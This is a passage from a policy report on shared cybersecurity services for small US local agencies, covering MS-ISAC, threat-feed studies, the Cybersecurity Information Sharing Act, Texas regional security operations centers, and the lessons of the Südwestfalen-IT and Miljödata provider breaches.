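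The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that Carlos Kizzee, who runs strategy for MS-ISAC, told county officials in October 2026 that the center wants to turn each new threat into an alert immediately. Public accounts give times for only part of this process. In *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* ("SLTT" means state, local, tribal and territorial), Kizzee (2026) describes a warning that began with the center's own staff. On March 3, 2026, days after the conflict with Iran began, nearly 3,700 participants joined a call about the threat. The next day, staff looked for members' networks that Iran-linked groups might attack. Sending notices to 57 organizations took them under an hour. Kizzee does not say how many of the 57 fixed the problem, or how soon.

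### Services that work without local staff

Before a computer opens a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. To use MS-ISAC's Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting (MDBR) service, an agency changes its settings so that these lookups go to the company Akamai's servers. The servers compare each lookup with a list of known and suspected malicious domains and block any match, according to the Center for Internet Security's *How does MDBR work?* The agency gets a weekly report, but the blocking works whether or not anyone reads it.

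| Service | What the agency has to do | What happens if nobody is on duty | Public figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocking | Change its DNS settings once | Listed websites stay blocked | More than 300 organizations in 2020 |
| Managed endpoint protection | Install a program on each computer | The program stops malware it recognizes, and outside analysts can respond | No current count |
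| Intrusion sensors, which the center calls Albert | Put a sensor on its network | Outside analysts see suspicious traffic, but someone at the agency has to deal with it | No current count |
| Alerts and advisories | Read them and act | Nothing | Nearly 3,700 participants on the March 2026 call |

Domain blocking can probably stop fewer ransomware infections than the Center for Internet Security claims. The center's *Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting (MDBR)* says it can stop the vast majority by preventing the first contact with the website that delivers the malware. But identity problems were behind most of the incidents Sophos studied, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password does not need an employee's computer to visit a malicious website. Domain blocking also would not have stopped the water attackers of July 2026, who reached the controllers directly from the internet.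 It may still interrupt such an attack later, if the intruder's software has to contact a listed domain.

The service blocked 7.8 billion of 908 billion requests in 2022, just under 1%, according to the Center for Internet Security's *How to Strengthen Your Web Security Your Way*. One infected computer can repeat the same request thousands of times, so the number of blocked requests is not a count of attacks prevented.

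Current figures for how many agencies use each service are scarce. The 2020 figure in the table comes from the Center for Internet Security's *Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting (MDBR) Newest Service for U.S. SLTTs*, which covers the first five weeks. More than 18,500 government bodies used MS-ISAC when it was free. Even if all of them had been local governments, they would have been about one in five of the country's total. Since the center began charging, 16 states have bought memberships that cover every level of government in the state. A town in one of those states still has to sign up and change its settings, so the number of agencies covered does not show how many are protected.

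Some of the most useful services cost extra or may not last. Of the services listed, endpoint protection comes closest to having a security employee, because it can act on a computer at night. Agencies that received it with federal money could keep it until September 30, 2026, if they joined MS-ISAC, but the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* did not promise coverage after that date.

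Agencies that do not join still get some information, but later. Advisories typically reach the public within 72 hours of going to members, and finished analysis does so after about two weeks. The free list of indicators, such as malicious web addresses, contains only those that came from open sources or that the center no longer sees in members' cases. The delay does little harm when the advice is to install a patch, because the flaw remains dangerous until the agency fixes it. It matters much more for a web address that criminals may abandon within a day.

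Kizzee cites a 2025 study that put the market value of the membership services at more than $200,000 for a single organization. An agency without analysts would get less, because it has nobody to read the threat reports that account for part of that value.

### Centers for water, power, schools and elections

The other centers differ mainly in who has to pay.

- **Water:** WaterISAC, the sector's older center, depends on members' dues. A newer body, the Water Watch Center, opened in August 2026 after the summer's attacks. By late November more than 100 systems had contacted it, and utilities in 26 states had signed up, according to Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*. That is fast growth, but 100 systems are about one in 500 of the country's community water systems.
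- **Electricity:** The sector's center, E-ISAC, belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Mandatory charges on the industry pay for it, so a utility cannot save money by dropping out.
- **Schools:** K12 SIX, a nonprofit for school districts, depends on dues.
- **Elections:** The Center for Internet Security used to run a separate center for election offices, whose members now have to buy MS-ISAC membership to keep their benefits.

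Published data do not allow a fair comparison of how many small members each center reaches, but funding arrangements suggest which centers are most vulnerable to free riding. In Varian's model, voluntary contributions raise too little money. The electricity sector avoids this problem by making charges compulsory. The water sector has the most very small operators, and its older center has no income from compulsory charges. Public utilities and school districts can instead join MS-ISAC, which would give them domain blocking as well as warnings.

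### How good are shared indicators?

Research has found that different sources of threat data rarely list the same indicators. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared data from two leading commercial vendors, which together had supplied 420,173 indicators between 2013 and 2018. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. When both vendors listed an indicator, the later one did so a month after the first on average.

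The comparison favored the vendors because it counted a match even if the two listings were almost a year apart. If the vendors found indicators independently and in similar numbers, an overlap this small would mean that each missed more than nine in ten of the indicators in use. Their coverage may be better than that, since they watch different customers and would see different attacks. The vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, so most small public agencies could not buy even one feed. A center can buy or collect several and combine them once for everybody.

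Free sources have similar gaps. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 6 million records from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. Only 4.1% of the records appeared at more than one provider. The sources shared 72% of web addresses on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files and links. The signatures that identify malicious files arrived much later. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours, so many of the signatures were probably useless by the time they were shared.

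Many of the public records also need a person to interpret them. Over half of the indicators described the threat in narrative form, and only 0.09% contained a rule that software could use to detect an attack. An agency with no analysts cannot use the narrative indicators unless someone else turns them into a block list.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who buy threat data, mostly at large organizations in the Netherlands, and found that they cared less about how many threats a feed missed than about how much of their analysts' time it saved. A town has even less analyst time, which is another argument for services that need none.

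Sharing can still reveal threats that existing defenses miss, especially new ones. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* examined a list of malicious domains published by a volunteer community formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing defenses already knew 58.4% of the whole list but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. Local governments face scams that copy their tax notices and invoices, so a center that collects their reports may have a similar advantage, but the study did not test that.

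*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat indicators from social media, and compares its results with six public feeds over 31 days. The system was first to report 18.7% of the 1,126 indicators that appeared in both, and the feeds were at least as early for the rest. But the feeds lacked most of what the system found. PhishTank, a public list of fraudulent websites, was missing 95.4% of the system's relevant finds.

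*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) ranks sources of publicly available information (OSINT) by how many cases they covered. Free research from security companies did best. With that research excluded, government advisories came first, at 27.8%. If two feeds rarely list the same thing, buying the second adds many new indicators, although nobody knows how many of them would matter to a given town. The low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found therefore does not support the paper's suggestion that paid feeds would add little.

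### What inspectors found about automated sharing

To join CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service, an organization signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. A town with no technical staff cannot easily do that, so it would have to benefit through a center. CyberScoop points out that some participants are centers that may include hundreds of organizations, so the fall in participation since 2020 does not show how many organizations lost access.

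The system costs about $1 million a month, according to the DHS OIG. That comes to roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Most of the 2024 indicators came from one company, a security platform that passes on data from its own customers, so its share may represent many organizations.

The inspectors asked 135 participants how useful the system was. The 10 that replied, all of them private, found it useful. People who get nothing from a service have little reason to answer questions about it, so we can infer almost nothing about the other 125 from these replies. CISA promised to weigh the system's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

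### Attackers who keep changing addresses

Block lists work only against addresses that attackers reuse. Suppose a criminal uses one domain for 24 hours against many towns, and a center blocks it six hours after the first attack. The list then protects members for the remaining 18 hours. If the criminal switches to a new domain every six hours, the list protects nobody. Nor can it stop a criminal who uses a different domain for each town, however quickly the center acts.

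Attackers could easily switch domain names even without AI. Criminals bought at least 10% of all new generic domain names (those with endings such as .com) in 2025, and the true share may be closer to 20%, according to the consulting group Interisle (2026). AI can make switching even easier. It can also rewrite malicious files, much as it seems to have rewritten failed commands in the UK school attack, so a signature that matches one exact file won't catch the next version.

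Nobody has measured whether AI makes indicators go out of date faster. Lists of addresses and file signatures will probably stop fewer of the attacks that use AI well, while still stopping the many that do not. Advice on closing off ways in should last longer, because an attacker who rewrites every command still needs a password to guess, a link between two networks or a controller on the open internet. Someone has to carry out that advice, though, so faster attackers do the most harm to the services that help agencies without staff.

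### The legal protection for sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the legal risk that makes companies hesitate to share signs of an attack. It is often called CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- Private organizations that share threat information under the act are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims.
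- Shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure rules, and those who share it have to remove personal information first.
- Any organization, including a government body, may have a private company monitor and secure its computers.

Towns probably gain more from the public-records exemption and outside monitoring than from the antitrust protection. Without the exemption, a reporter could use a state's public-records law to ask for details of a town's weaknesses, and an agency without analysts needs outside monitoring.

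GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the law had contributed to more sharing and led to the automated tools. The Congressional Research Service gives the law less credit for the tools because the Department of Homeland Security was already working on the automated system under earlier authority.

Congress has kept the law alive in short steps since its first ten years ran out:

- **September 30, 2025:** The law expired.
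- **November 12, 2025:** Congress restored it until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.
- **February 3, 2026:** After a second lapse of a few days, a spending law extended it to September 30, 2026. The extension also applied retroactively to the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
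- **September 2026:** A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.
- **December 8, 2026:** House members introduced another stopgap, which would extend the law to March 19, 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, refuses a long extension unless it also restricts the government's contacts with social media companies. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the law for ten years, as 35 business groups have asked, but the Senate version would not. A longer renewal may become easier in 2027, when Democrats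 take control of the Senate and Paul is due to give up the chair.

Sharing slowed during the lapses but did not stop. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors renewal, reports that companies consulted lawyers more often before sharing. The security chief of the health sector's center also saw less willingness to share with the federal government. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there had not been "too much change", though uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. The Congressional Research Service had warned that the market for security services might collapse without the law, but nothing like that happened during either lapse.

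Towns would feel a lapse in the law indirectly, through companies sharing less with the centers. This would be hard to detect in the autumn of 2025, because MS-ISAC's remaining federal funding ended on the day the law expired. Daniel reports fewer alerts from CISA in the past year, which he attributes to staff and funding cuts. The national standards institute now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it catalogs. An agency with no analysts depends on others to explain which flaws matter, so it may lose more from these cutbacks than from a short lapse in the law.

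The act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions already cover much of what companies would need to share about AI attacks, but would like Congress to update them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions also leave out operational technology, so the act less clearly protects a warning about a water utility's controllers than one about an office computer.

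## Do shared security operations work better than advice?

Shared security operations centers do work that information-sharing centers leave to their members, such as checking alerts and, in some arrangements, disconnecting an infected computer. For an agency with no security staff, that should help far more than a warning. But several programs leave the disconnecting to a local employee, so if nobody answers the phone at night, the center has provided only another warning.

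### How a center takes on a member

The University of Texas at Austin runs one of the regional centers that Texas pays for, known as UT-RSOC. According to UT-RSOC's *Cybersecurity Services* and the center's guide for new partners, a school district that wants full monitoring goes through roughly these steps:

1. The district has a 30-minute call with the center and signs a free contract.
2. It gives the center its domain names, its internet addresses and the names of people to contact, and chooses how analysts should reach them.
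3. It connects its computers. Many districts already have endpoint detection and response (EDR), a program on each computer that records what the machine does and can cut it off from the network. The center works with most common brands. It can also supply equipment that copies traffic passing between computers.
4. Records from all these sources go into one database, where software compares them and raises alerts.
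5. Analysts check the alerts, throw out the false ones and contact the district about the rest.
6. Someone isolates the infected computer or locks the stolen account.

Collecting the records takes more effort than it seems. OmniSOC, a shared security center for universities, based at Indiana University, checks the quality of each member's data, converts it into a common format, and writes detection rules before live monitoring starts.

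The Austin center provides some services even to agencies that have not signed an agreement. It looks for their stolen passwords on criminal websites, tests whether the passwords still work, and searches for equipment that outsiders can reach. The equipment search might have found some of the water controllers that attackers reached in July 2026. But the center starts from the addresses an agency knows about, so it may miss a cellular modem that a contractor installed without telling anyone.

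For members that cannot manage complex software, UT-RSOC added a service that watches DNS lookups for signs of infection (*UT RSOC Expands Partner Services with MDBR+ and Isora GRC*, 2026). It resembles MS-ISAC's domain blocking, except that analysts also help the member work out which machines are affected.

### Who may disconnect a computer

How fast a center can act depends on whether its analysts may isolate a computer themselves. Suppose an intruder enters a school district's network at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and analysts confirm it at 2:20. If they have the authority, they can take the affected computer off the network within minutes. If they can only call the district, and nobody answers until 8 a.m. on Monday, the intruder will have had access for 54 hours.

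Under the University of Texas at Austin's *Interlocal Cooperation Contract* with the Wichita Falls school district, the center supplies the tools, watches for security events, reports on them and notifies the district when one needs follow-up. The district must make people available to act within a "mutually agreed upon timeframe". The contract doesn't set a response time in minutes for either side or guarantee that the service will stop every attack.

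The *Texas Cyber Command* chapter of the Texas Government Code allows regional security operations centers to respond immediately to intrusions and to isolate and contain them. The Austin center, UT-RSOC, says it offers automatic isolation of computers and suspension of accounts as an option. The number of members that have turned this option on would be more informative than the number that have joined.

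Isolating the wrong computer also costs money. Suppose the mistake costs $50 because a clerk cannot work for an hour, while isolating an infected computer saves the district $100,000 in recovery. Analysts should then isolate a computer whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above one in 2,000. But wrongly isolating a computer used to dispatch ambulances could lead to a death, so someone who knows what the computer does should probably decide.

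A town could therefore let analysts isolate office computers at any hour but require a phone call before they isolate dispatch desks or pump controls. Members of the Austin center can already write their own rules for alerts and automated responses, so they could do this now. The harder part is knowing which computer does what, since many towns do not have an inventory.

Some centers start with much less access. The Western Australian government's center, WA SOC, has a basic level called "advisory", in which its automated accounts can read a member's alerts and device information but change nothing. Higher levels are optional. Read-only access is easier to agree to, but someone outside the center then has to isolate devices.

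### Texas's university centers

Texas created its regional centers after the 2019 ransomware attack on 23 local governments. A 2021 law authorized them but allowed the state to open a second only if the first succeeded. Angelo State University opened the pilot in January 2023. The University of Texas at Austin and the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley followed in 2024, according to the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Whole of State in the Lone Star State* (2025). By May 2025 the three centers served 65 of the state's 254 counties. The original plan was for 12 regions, according to Industry Insider's *Texas Forging Ahead With Regional Security Operations Centers*.

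Angelo State's security operations center signed up its 100th client after three years, and its staff and students protect nearly 40,000 computers around the clock (San Angelo LIVE!, *ASU RSOC Reaches 100 Municipal Cybersecurity Clients in Just 3 Years*, 2026). That is an average of almost 400 computers per client, at least four times as many as in the town whose systems Dzimiela's team rebuilt in 2019. A few large clients could account for much of that average, but it suggests that the center's typical client is not among the smallest agencies.

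The Austin center is harder to measure. Severson (2026), in *Longhorns Strengthen Texas Cybersecurity From a New Home on Campus*, reports that it supports more than 3,300 local institutions. The Wichita Falls contract, however, is number 296. If the university numbers its contracts in order, fewer than one in ten of those institutions had signed up for full monitoring by the time Wichita Falls signed. Most of the others probably get the outside checks, which require no contract and sometimes no request. UT-RSOC tells Texas agencies there is a good chance it already supports them.

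Contracts have come in much faster lately. The center announced one new member in November 2025, the Hutto school district (UT-RSOC, 2025). Its June 2026 list has dozens of names (UT-RSOC, 2026). Of the first 30 in alphabetical order, 23 are school districts, one is a county and one is a city. The districts range from tiny Dime Box to Fort Bend, one of the largest in the state.

Texas has more than 5,000 local government bodies, according to StateTech (2025). Angelo State and Austin together have about 400 signed members, or roughly 8% of that number. The share is inexact because Austin's members include private schools and the count leaves out the Rio Grande Valley. Joining is voluntary and free, but membership may be low because the centers are young and because members must supply staff to install the tools and follow up on alerts. The agencies that most need a center have the fewest staff.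 The many school districts on the Austin lists fit this second explanation, because a district often has a technology director when a town of the same size does not. One such director told UT-RSOC that the service had not added to the staff's workload, but the center chose which comments to publish.

Members pay nothing, so the state's cost per member has to be estimated. According to an undated Angelo State University announcement, the center has 12 certified analysts. At the wages used earlier for a monitoring seat, they would cost between $901,000 and $1.55 million a year, or $9,000 to $15,500 for each of 100 clients. This estimate excludes software, students and supervisors. The state's latest budget request includes $31 million over two years to run and expand the regional centers. Divided among 400 members, that would be about $39,000 a year each, or $19,000 if membership doubled.

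Both figures are well above the $6,700 that each of 100 agencies would pay to share one monitoring seat. The regional centers also respond to incidents, train staff and provide tools, and the budget figure includes money for growth. Even so, $39,000 is a good price for round-the-clock monitoring by people, which a town could not buy with an entire $100,000 security budget.

| Program | Members or users | Staff | Price to the member |
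|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | About 300 contracts; outside checks for many more | Professionals and 78 students | Free for now |
| Angelo State, Texas | 100 clients | 12 analysts (undated) and 63 students in 2025 | Free |
| Arizona | About 400 state and local bodies in its information-sharing network | State analysts, with college students in a pilot | Free |
| New York | Five cities and more than 50 counties in about 2023 | State and New York City staff | Free |

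### What Texas Cyber Command changes

In 2025 Texas moved its cybersecurity work from the Department of Information Resources to a new agency, Texas Cyber Command, which now oversees the regional centers. The legislature set aside $135 million to run it through 2027, according to StateScoop. An estimate for the Texas Legislature put the cost at $68 million to $72 million a year, with 130 staff from 2027.

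Texas Cyber Command had 48 employees in May 2026 and could see into only part of the state government's own networks, according to its *Agency Strategic Plan*. Industry Insider's *Cyber Command Chief Outlines Progress, Plans for Legislature* reports that the agency had set up most of its core structure about a year after the law passed. But the agency's *Operations* page still lists the threat intelligence center, the forensics laboratory, and the body that is meant to share warnings with local governments as works in progress, so towns do not yet have the main benefits of the new agency.

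A town may also have to start paying. The law lets the command recover its costs from local governments that contract with it when that is "reasonable and practical", and under the strategic plan it would do so routinely. The Wichita Falls contract offers some protection because it keeps the regional centers free as long as the state pays for them and requires a new agreement, signed by the member, for any charge. Industry Insider's *Texas Cyber Command LAR Seeks $235M in Exceptional Items* reports that the command's latest budget request asked the legislature for about $54 million to keep up inherited services and replace the fees that used to support some of them. The state seems to be planning for fees while asking for money that would make some of them unnecessary.

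Charging fees would show whether members value the monitoring as much as they say. Local governments could refuse to pay, because the command is not allowed to require them to buy particular systems, and either side can end the Austin contract with 60 days' notice. A town that relies on a free service for its security would then have two months to find another.

### Tools that a state buys for everyone

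A state can also buy protective software and give it to local governments, with or without a regional center to watch the alerts. According to the National Governors Association, 65% of states said in a 2019 survey that they provided security infrastructure or services to local governments, although what they provided varied widely.

Most New York counties joined a shared security program within about a year. In 2022 the state announced a $30 million program that offered counties and five cities (Albany, Buffalo, Rochester, Syracuse and Yonkers) free endpoint detection and response software from CrowdStrike, with 24-hour monitoring, as Route Fifty's *Counties get no-cost endpoint detection and response services* (2022) reports. All five cities and more than 50 counties had accepted by about 2023, according to Government Technology's *New York State’s Local Cybersecurity Support Sees Strong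 Uptake*. StateScoop put the number of eligible counties at 62, so more than 80% joined. Five of the 62 make up New York City, which helps run the state's joint operations center, so the share among the other counties was probably higher.

That is about ten times the share that has signed up in Texas, but New York had to persuade fewer than 70 bodies, most of them large enough to have technology staff, while Texas has thousands to persuade, including towns with no technology staff. New York's first offer did not extend to its villages or school districts, so it is weak evidence of how the smallest agencies would respond. Spread across 62 counties and five cities, $30 million comes to about $450,000 each, which is an upper limit on what the software cost because it was only one part of the program.

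Arizona started with a network for sharing warnings, which now covers about 400 state and local bodies, and then began giving away security tools. Ryan Murray, the state's security chief, told GovLoop's *Cybersecurity Is Now a Shared Mission* that many sellers will not talk to a customer with fewer than 1,000 users. A state can get past that by buying for everyone. Cities, schools and tribal agencies can get endpoint detection and response (EDR), a second login step, staff training and protection for their public websites, and Arizona has used federal grants to hire contractors who set the tools up.

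Arizona's package also includes a system through which the state can send software updates and patches to connected computers. This matters because most shared services find problems but leave members to patch them. Murray promises that the state will change nothing without local approval, and after setup local staff run their own systems. He and his staff drove around the state to explain this in person. The promise probably brought in towns that would otherwise have refused, but it also means that patches can be delayed when a town is slow to approve them. An agency could avoid this by approving routine patches in advance, as it could for isolation.

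Whether a town can get free help from its state depends on where it is. StateScoop's *State cyber organizations provide good ROI, UC Berkeley researchers find* lists regional centers in Arizona, Louisiana, Oregon, South Carolina and Texas. The 2026 NASCIO-Deloitte survey, which GovLoop cites, found that 46% of states were giving more attention to the security of local governments and public colleges, while 38% were giving less.

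### Schools' own consortia

School districts shared services long before ransomware was a concern. Texas has 20 regional education service centers, and New York has Boards of Cooperative Educational Services, which sell districts services ranging from special education to payroll systems. In principle, a consortium like this is a good host for shared security because it already has contracts with its districts, a way to bill them, and staff who know the local technology directors.

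At least in Texas, a consortium has not brought its whole region with it when it joined. Region 13, the education service center for the Austin area, is on one of the UT-RSOC lists of new partners, but so are the Manor, Elgin and Marble Falls school districts, which belong to that region and signed for themselves. One agreement covering every district would save dozens of negotiations, but it would also commit each district to supplying people who respond to alerts. A consortium cannot promise that on a district's behalf unless its own staff do the responding. A consortium that already manages its districts' networks could respond to alerts itself, since it has the passwords and knows the equipment.

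### Wales, the Netherlands and Norway

European municipalities have pooled monitoring and response through bodies that already existed. Wales has the closest equivalent to the American regional centers, a shared center called CymruSOC that the Welsh Government launched in 2024 for local councils and fire services. One council manages it for the rest, and a private company, Socura, does the monitoring. Wales has only 22 councils, each far larger than a typical American town, so a single contract can cover most of local government there.

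Every Dutch municipality belongs to the Association of Netherlands Municipalities, which has run an information security service for them since 2013. The service did not have to recruit members one by one, and it can warn them all at once and help them with incidents. It mostly gives advice and coordinates. Municipalities that want someone to watch their networks buy that separately, and the association has arranged joint purchasing for it.

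Norway's national health network has a security team that began in the health service and now serves municipalities as well as hospitals. Connecting members is much of the work of starting a center, and a good part of it was already done because the municipalities provide primary care and were already using the network.

The national association solves the problem of uptake, but only for advice and help after an incident. Central purchasing, as in Arizona and New York, gives small agencies access to analysts but leaves the contract to settle who may isolate a computer. Compulsory membership would increase uptake the most, and might be the only way to reach an agency that has never answered an email about security, but it would not give that agency someone to answer the phone at night. A state that required towns to join would also have to respond to the alerts itself, or most of them would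 go to towns with no one to act on them.

American states are far from requiring agencies to join shared security operations. In Texas, agencies choose whether to join a regional center, but those that join must follow its security guidelines.

### Students on the night shift

Critics of the university model can point out that the people guarding a county's network may be sophomores. The Austin center employs 78 student analysts, and each completes 300 hours of training before serving clients, about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. If each then works ten hours a week, they supply 780 hours a week, enough to keep four or five people on duty at any time. But shifts may be harder to fill during exams and summer break, and attackers have often chosen holidays.

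Professional staff work alongside the students in Austin and at Angelo State. In Arizona's pilot, students filter out false alarms so that senior analysts can concentrate on the rest, which is a sensible use of beginners. But senior analysts never see a real alert that a student wrongly discards, so centers that rely on students ought to re-check a sample of the discarded alerts. Turnover is a permanent problem, since even students who join as freshmen leave within four years. But a center that pays students to work on real incidents also trains people whom towns might later hire, which few other employers competing with towns for staff do.

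The law that created Texas Cyber Command directs it to exclude non-US citizens from any organization it establishes or operates. If that extends to the university centers, they cannot hire international students. The same law requires the universities to control entry to their centers and restrict operational information to center staff. Until June 2026, Austin's students could work from any location and only sometimes came to an office, so controlling entry to it would have protected little. The new office in the campus library is therefore important for security.

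### Local control and private competitors

Some local officials fear that accepting a center's services means handing over control of their network. The Wichita Falls contract partly addresses this fear. The district keeps ownership of its data, and the university may use it only to provide the service. After the contract ends, the university tries to remove the data from active systems within 30 days, with exceptions for backups and legal requirements. But the district does lose some freedom. It agrees to follow the center's security recommendations, accepts the risk if it does not, and can have services suspended for failing to meet the standards. A district that can't afford to replace old software could therefore breach the contract without choosing to.

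Using one product for everyone makes it easier for a state to train its analysts, but it also makes every member dependent on one supplier. The Austin center reduces this dependence by working with whatever EDR a member already has.

Private security companies have reason to object to free public services, which displace some of their sales. One Austin member wrote that a free email tool had worked so well that the member was reviewing earlier security products it might no longer need. Dropping those products would save the member money as long as the state keeps paying for the free tool. But sellers that turn away customers with fewer than 1,000 users don't lose sales when those customers use a free service. UT-RSOC also tells members that it can work alongside the companies they already use, and Grace Menna of UC Berkeley, who has studied the state programs, told StateScoop that the country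 needs more private security companies.

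## Can a shared provider become the common point of failure?

A shared provider can become the common point of failure. In October 2023, criminals broke into Südwestfalen-IT, which runs computers for 72 local governments in western Germany, and all 72 suffered outages at the same time. The damage an intruder at a provider can do depends on what the members share with it. A monitoring center that can only read alerts is a much smaller risk than a provider that runs everything.

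### The attack on Südwestfalen-IT

Two municipal providers merged in 2018 to form Südwestfalen-IT. Its member towns, cities and districts own it, fund it through levies and send representatives to its governing assembly, according to Schmidt, Mahula and Crompvoets' *Lessons Learned for Local Cybersecurity* (2025). It supplied 22,000 workstations and about 160 applications for tasks such as registering residents and paying benefits. The attack affected 1.6 million residents, according to Südwestfalen-IT's *Ein Jahr nach dem Hackerangriff* (2024).

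The forensic report, Fielenbach's *Abschlussbericht Security Incident Südwestfalen-IT* (2024), dates the attackers' first known login to October 18. They came in through the VPN that lets staff work from outside the office. It ran on a Cisco firewall with a flaw that helps attackers guess passwords, and it did not require a second login step. They connected again at 11:34 a.m. on Sunday, October 29, and a minute later they were on a central server as the domain administrator. That account controls every computer in a Windows domain, a group of computers under one set of accounts.

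Security software flagged a network-scanning tool at 12:14 p.m. that Sunday but did not stop it. The encryption began at about 3:40 p.m., and Südwestfalen-IT's specialists did not respond until around 12:30 a.m. on Monday. Between 2:00 and 6:30 a.m. they shut down every server and cut the connections to customers. An analyst on duty on Sunday would have had more than three hours between the first alert and the start of encryption.

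The attackers probably got the administrator's password from a settings file, where it had been stored since 2014 in a form that anyone with an ordinary account could read and decode. Fielenbach considers this the most likely route but cannot prove it, because reading the file leaves no trace. Südwestfalen-IT delivered much of its software to all its customers through this one domain, so a single password was enough to disrupt every member.

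Cisco had published a warning about the VPN flaw in early September, some six weeks before the first known login, although Südwestfalen-IT (2024) described it as a "zero-day", a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. A law firm's compliance report found that two former directors had disregarded basic precautions, according to heise online's *After cyberattack*. The members had pooled their money to have specialists handle this kind of security work.

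### Eleven months of recovery

Some towns were hit harder than others. At the worst point, offices could not use telephones or email, pay social benefits, marry couples or issue driving licenses. Südwestfalen-IT stayed in crisis mode until September 30, 2024. By then, 98% of members' priority services were running again, according to Südwestfalen-IT (2024).

The attackers encrypted 961 computers, 615 of them servers. Südwestfalen-IT had to rebuild or individually check 1,463 servers, more than twice the number encrypted, because it could not trust a machine until someone had examined it. It also had to check and restore more than 700 backups one by one. Many applications differed from town to town, which slowed the work further, whereas the Texas victims of 2019 had nearly identical networks. Mirco Pinske, who became Südwestfalen-IT's director after the attack, now wants a single application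 for each task. That would make recovery faster, but a flaw in any of those applications would expose every member.

The provider's extra costs came to about €2.8 million by the end of September 2024, or roughly €39,000 per member. Its staff also spent about 43,000 hours on the crisis, or 25 people's work for a year. The €2.8 million is provisional and excludes the towns' own overtime and stopgap systems, as well as the time residents lost, so the true cost was higher, perhaps by a lot.

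### Administration rights, software and data

Members of a pool can depend on a provider for administration rights, for software or for storing data, and each dependence fails differently.

**Shared administration rights** cause the most damage because they let an intruder at the provider do whatever the provider can. In 2019, an attacker reached 23 local governments in Texas this way. Their contractor maintained its customers' computers through remote-access software, and the attacker used that access to send them ransomware. A town's own firewall was little help because it let the contractor through.

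When **shared software** fails, an agency usually loses one service. The May 2026 attack through Canvas, which reportedly has about 30 million users, disrupted more than 8,000 institutions, but a school that lost Canvas could still run its own network. One flaw reached so many schools because the company hosts Canvas centrally. When agencies run their own copies of software, as water utilities do with industrial controllers, an attacker has to reach them one at a time, but each agency also has to install its own patch.

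Shared data creates a risk that lasts after the service is back. Miljödata, a Swedish company, stores records of sick leave, rehabilitation and workplace injuries for employers, including 80% of Sweden's municipalities (Paganini, 2025, *200 Swedish municipalities impacted by a major cyberattack on IT provider*). Attackers got in on August 20, 2025. The attack reportedly affected about 200 of the country's 290 municipalities (Digital Watch, *Cyberattack on IT supplier affects hundreds of Swedish municipalities and regions*).

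The attackers again got in through a flaw in a security product. About a week before the attack, Miljödata had installed an outdated version of a firewall support component, with a critical flaw that the vendor had disclosed more than a year earlier. The attackers moved between servers for three days before they encrypted several of them and copied data. Miljödata monitored mainly for slow or broken services, so it received no alarm until the services failed, according to *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026).

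Customers found out late. Karlstad University was notified on Monday, August 25, two days after the encryption, according to its *Cyberattack on system provider*. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU) had the rehabilitation system running again on September 1, according to its *Cyber Incident at Miljödata Leads to Personal Data Leak* (2025). That outage was far shorter than the one in Germany, but on September 14 the attackers published some of the stolen data, which backups cannot reverse. Miljödata says about 2.2 million people were affected.

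### What an intruder could do with a monitoring service

| What the provider does | What an intruder there could do | What the member still has |
|---|---|---|
| Reads alerts only | Learn which members are weak, and where | All its systems |
| Reads alerts and can isolate computers | Cut off many members' computers at once | Its data, and its systems once someone reconnects them |
| Hosts one application | Steal the records in it and stop the service | Everything else |
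| Runs the whole network | Lock or steal everything, at every member | Paper, and any copies it keeps elsewhere |

A regional security operations center in Texas falls in the first or second row, depending on which options the member has chosen. An intruder there could do serious harm, especially by learning about unfixed weaknesses. But permission to read alerts would not let the intruder encrypt a town's tax records.

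The rows are less distinct than they look, because many EDR products also let an administrator run commands on a member's computer, which would let an intruder do far more than isolate it. A member should ask whether the center has that function switched on. The software can also fail without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, whose EDR software New York gives to its counties, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Those crashes did not depend on what rights a center had over its members' computers.

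Arizona's system for sending patches to towns is useful because it can change their computers, which also makes it worth breaking into. Agencies with no staff most need a provider with broad access, but they are also the least able to check how the provider uses that access.

### Would towns be safer apart?

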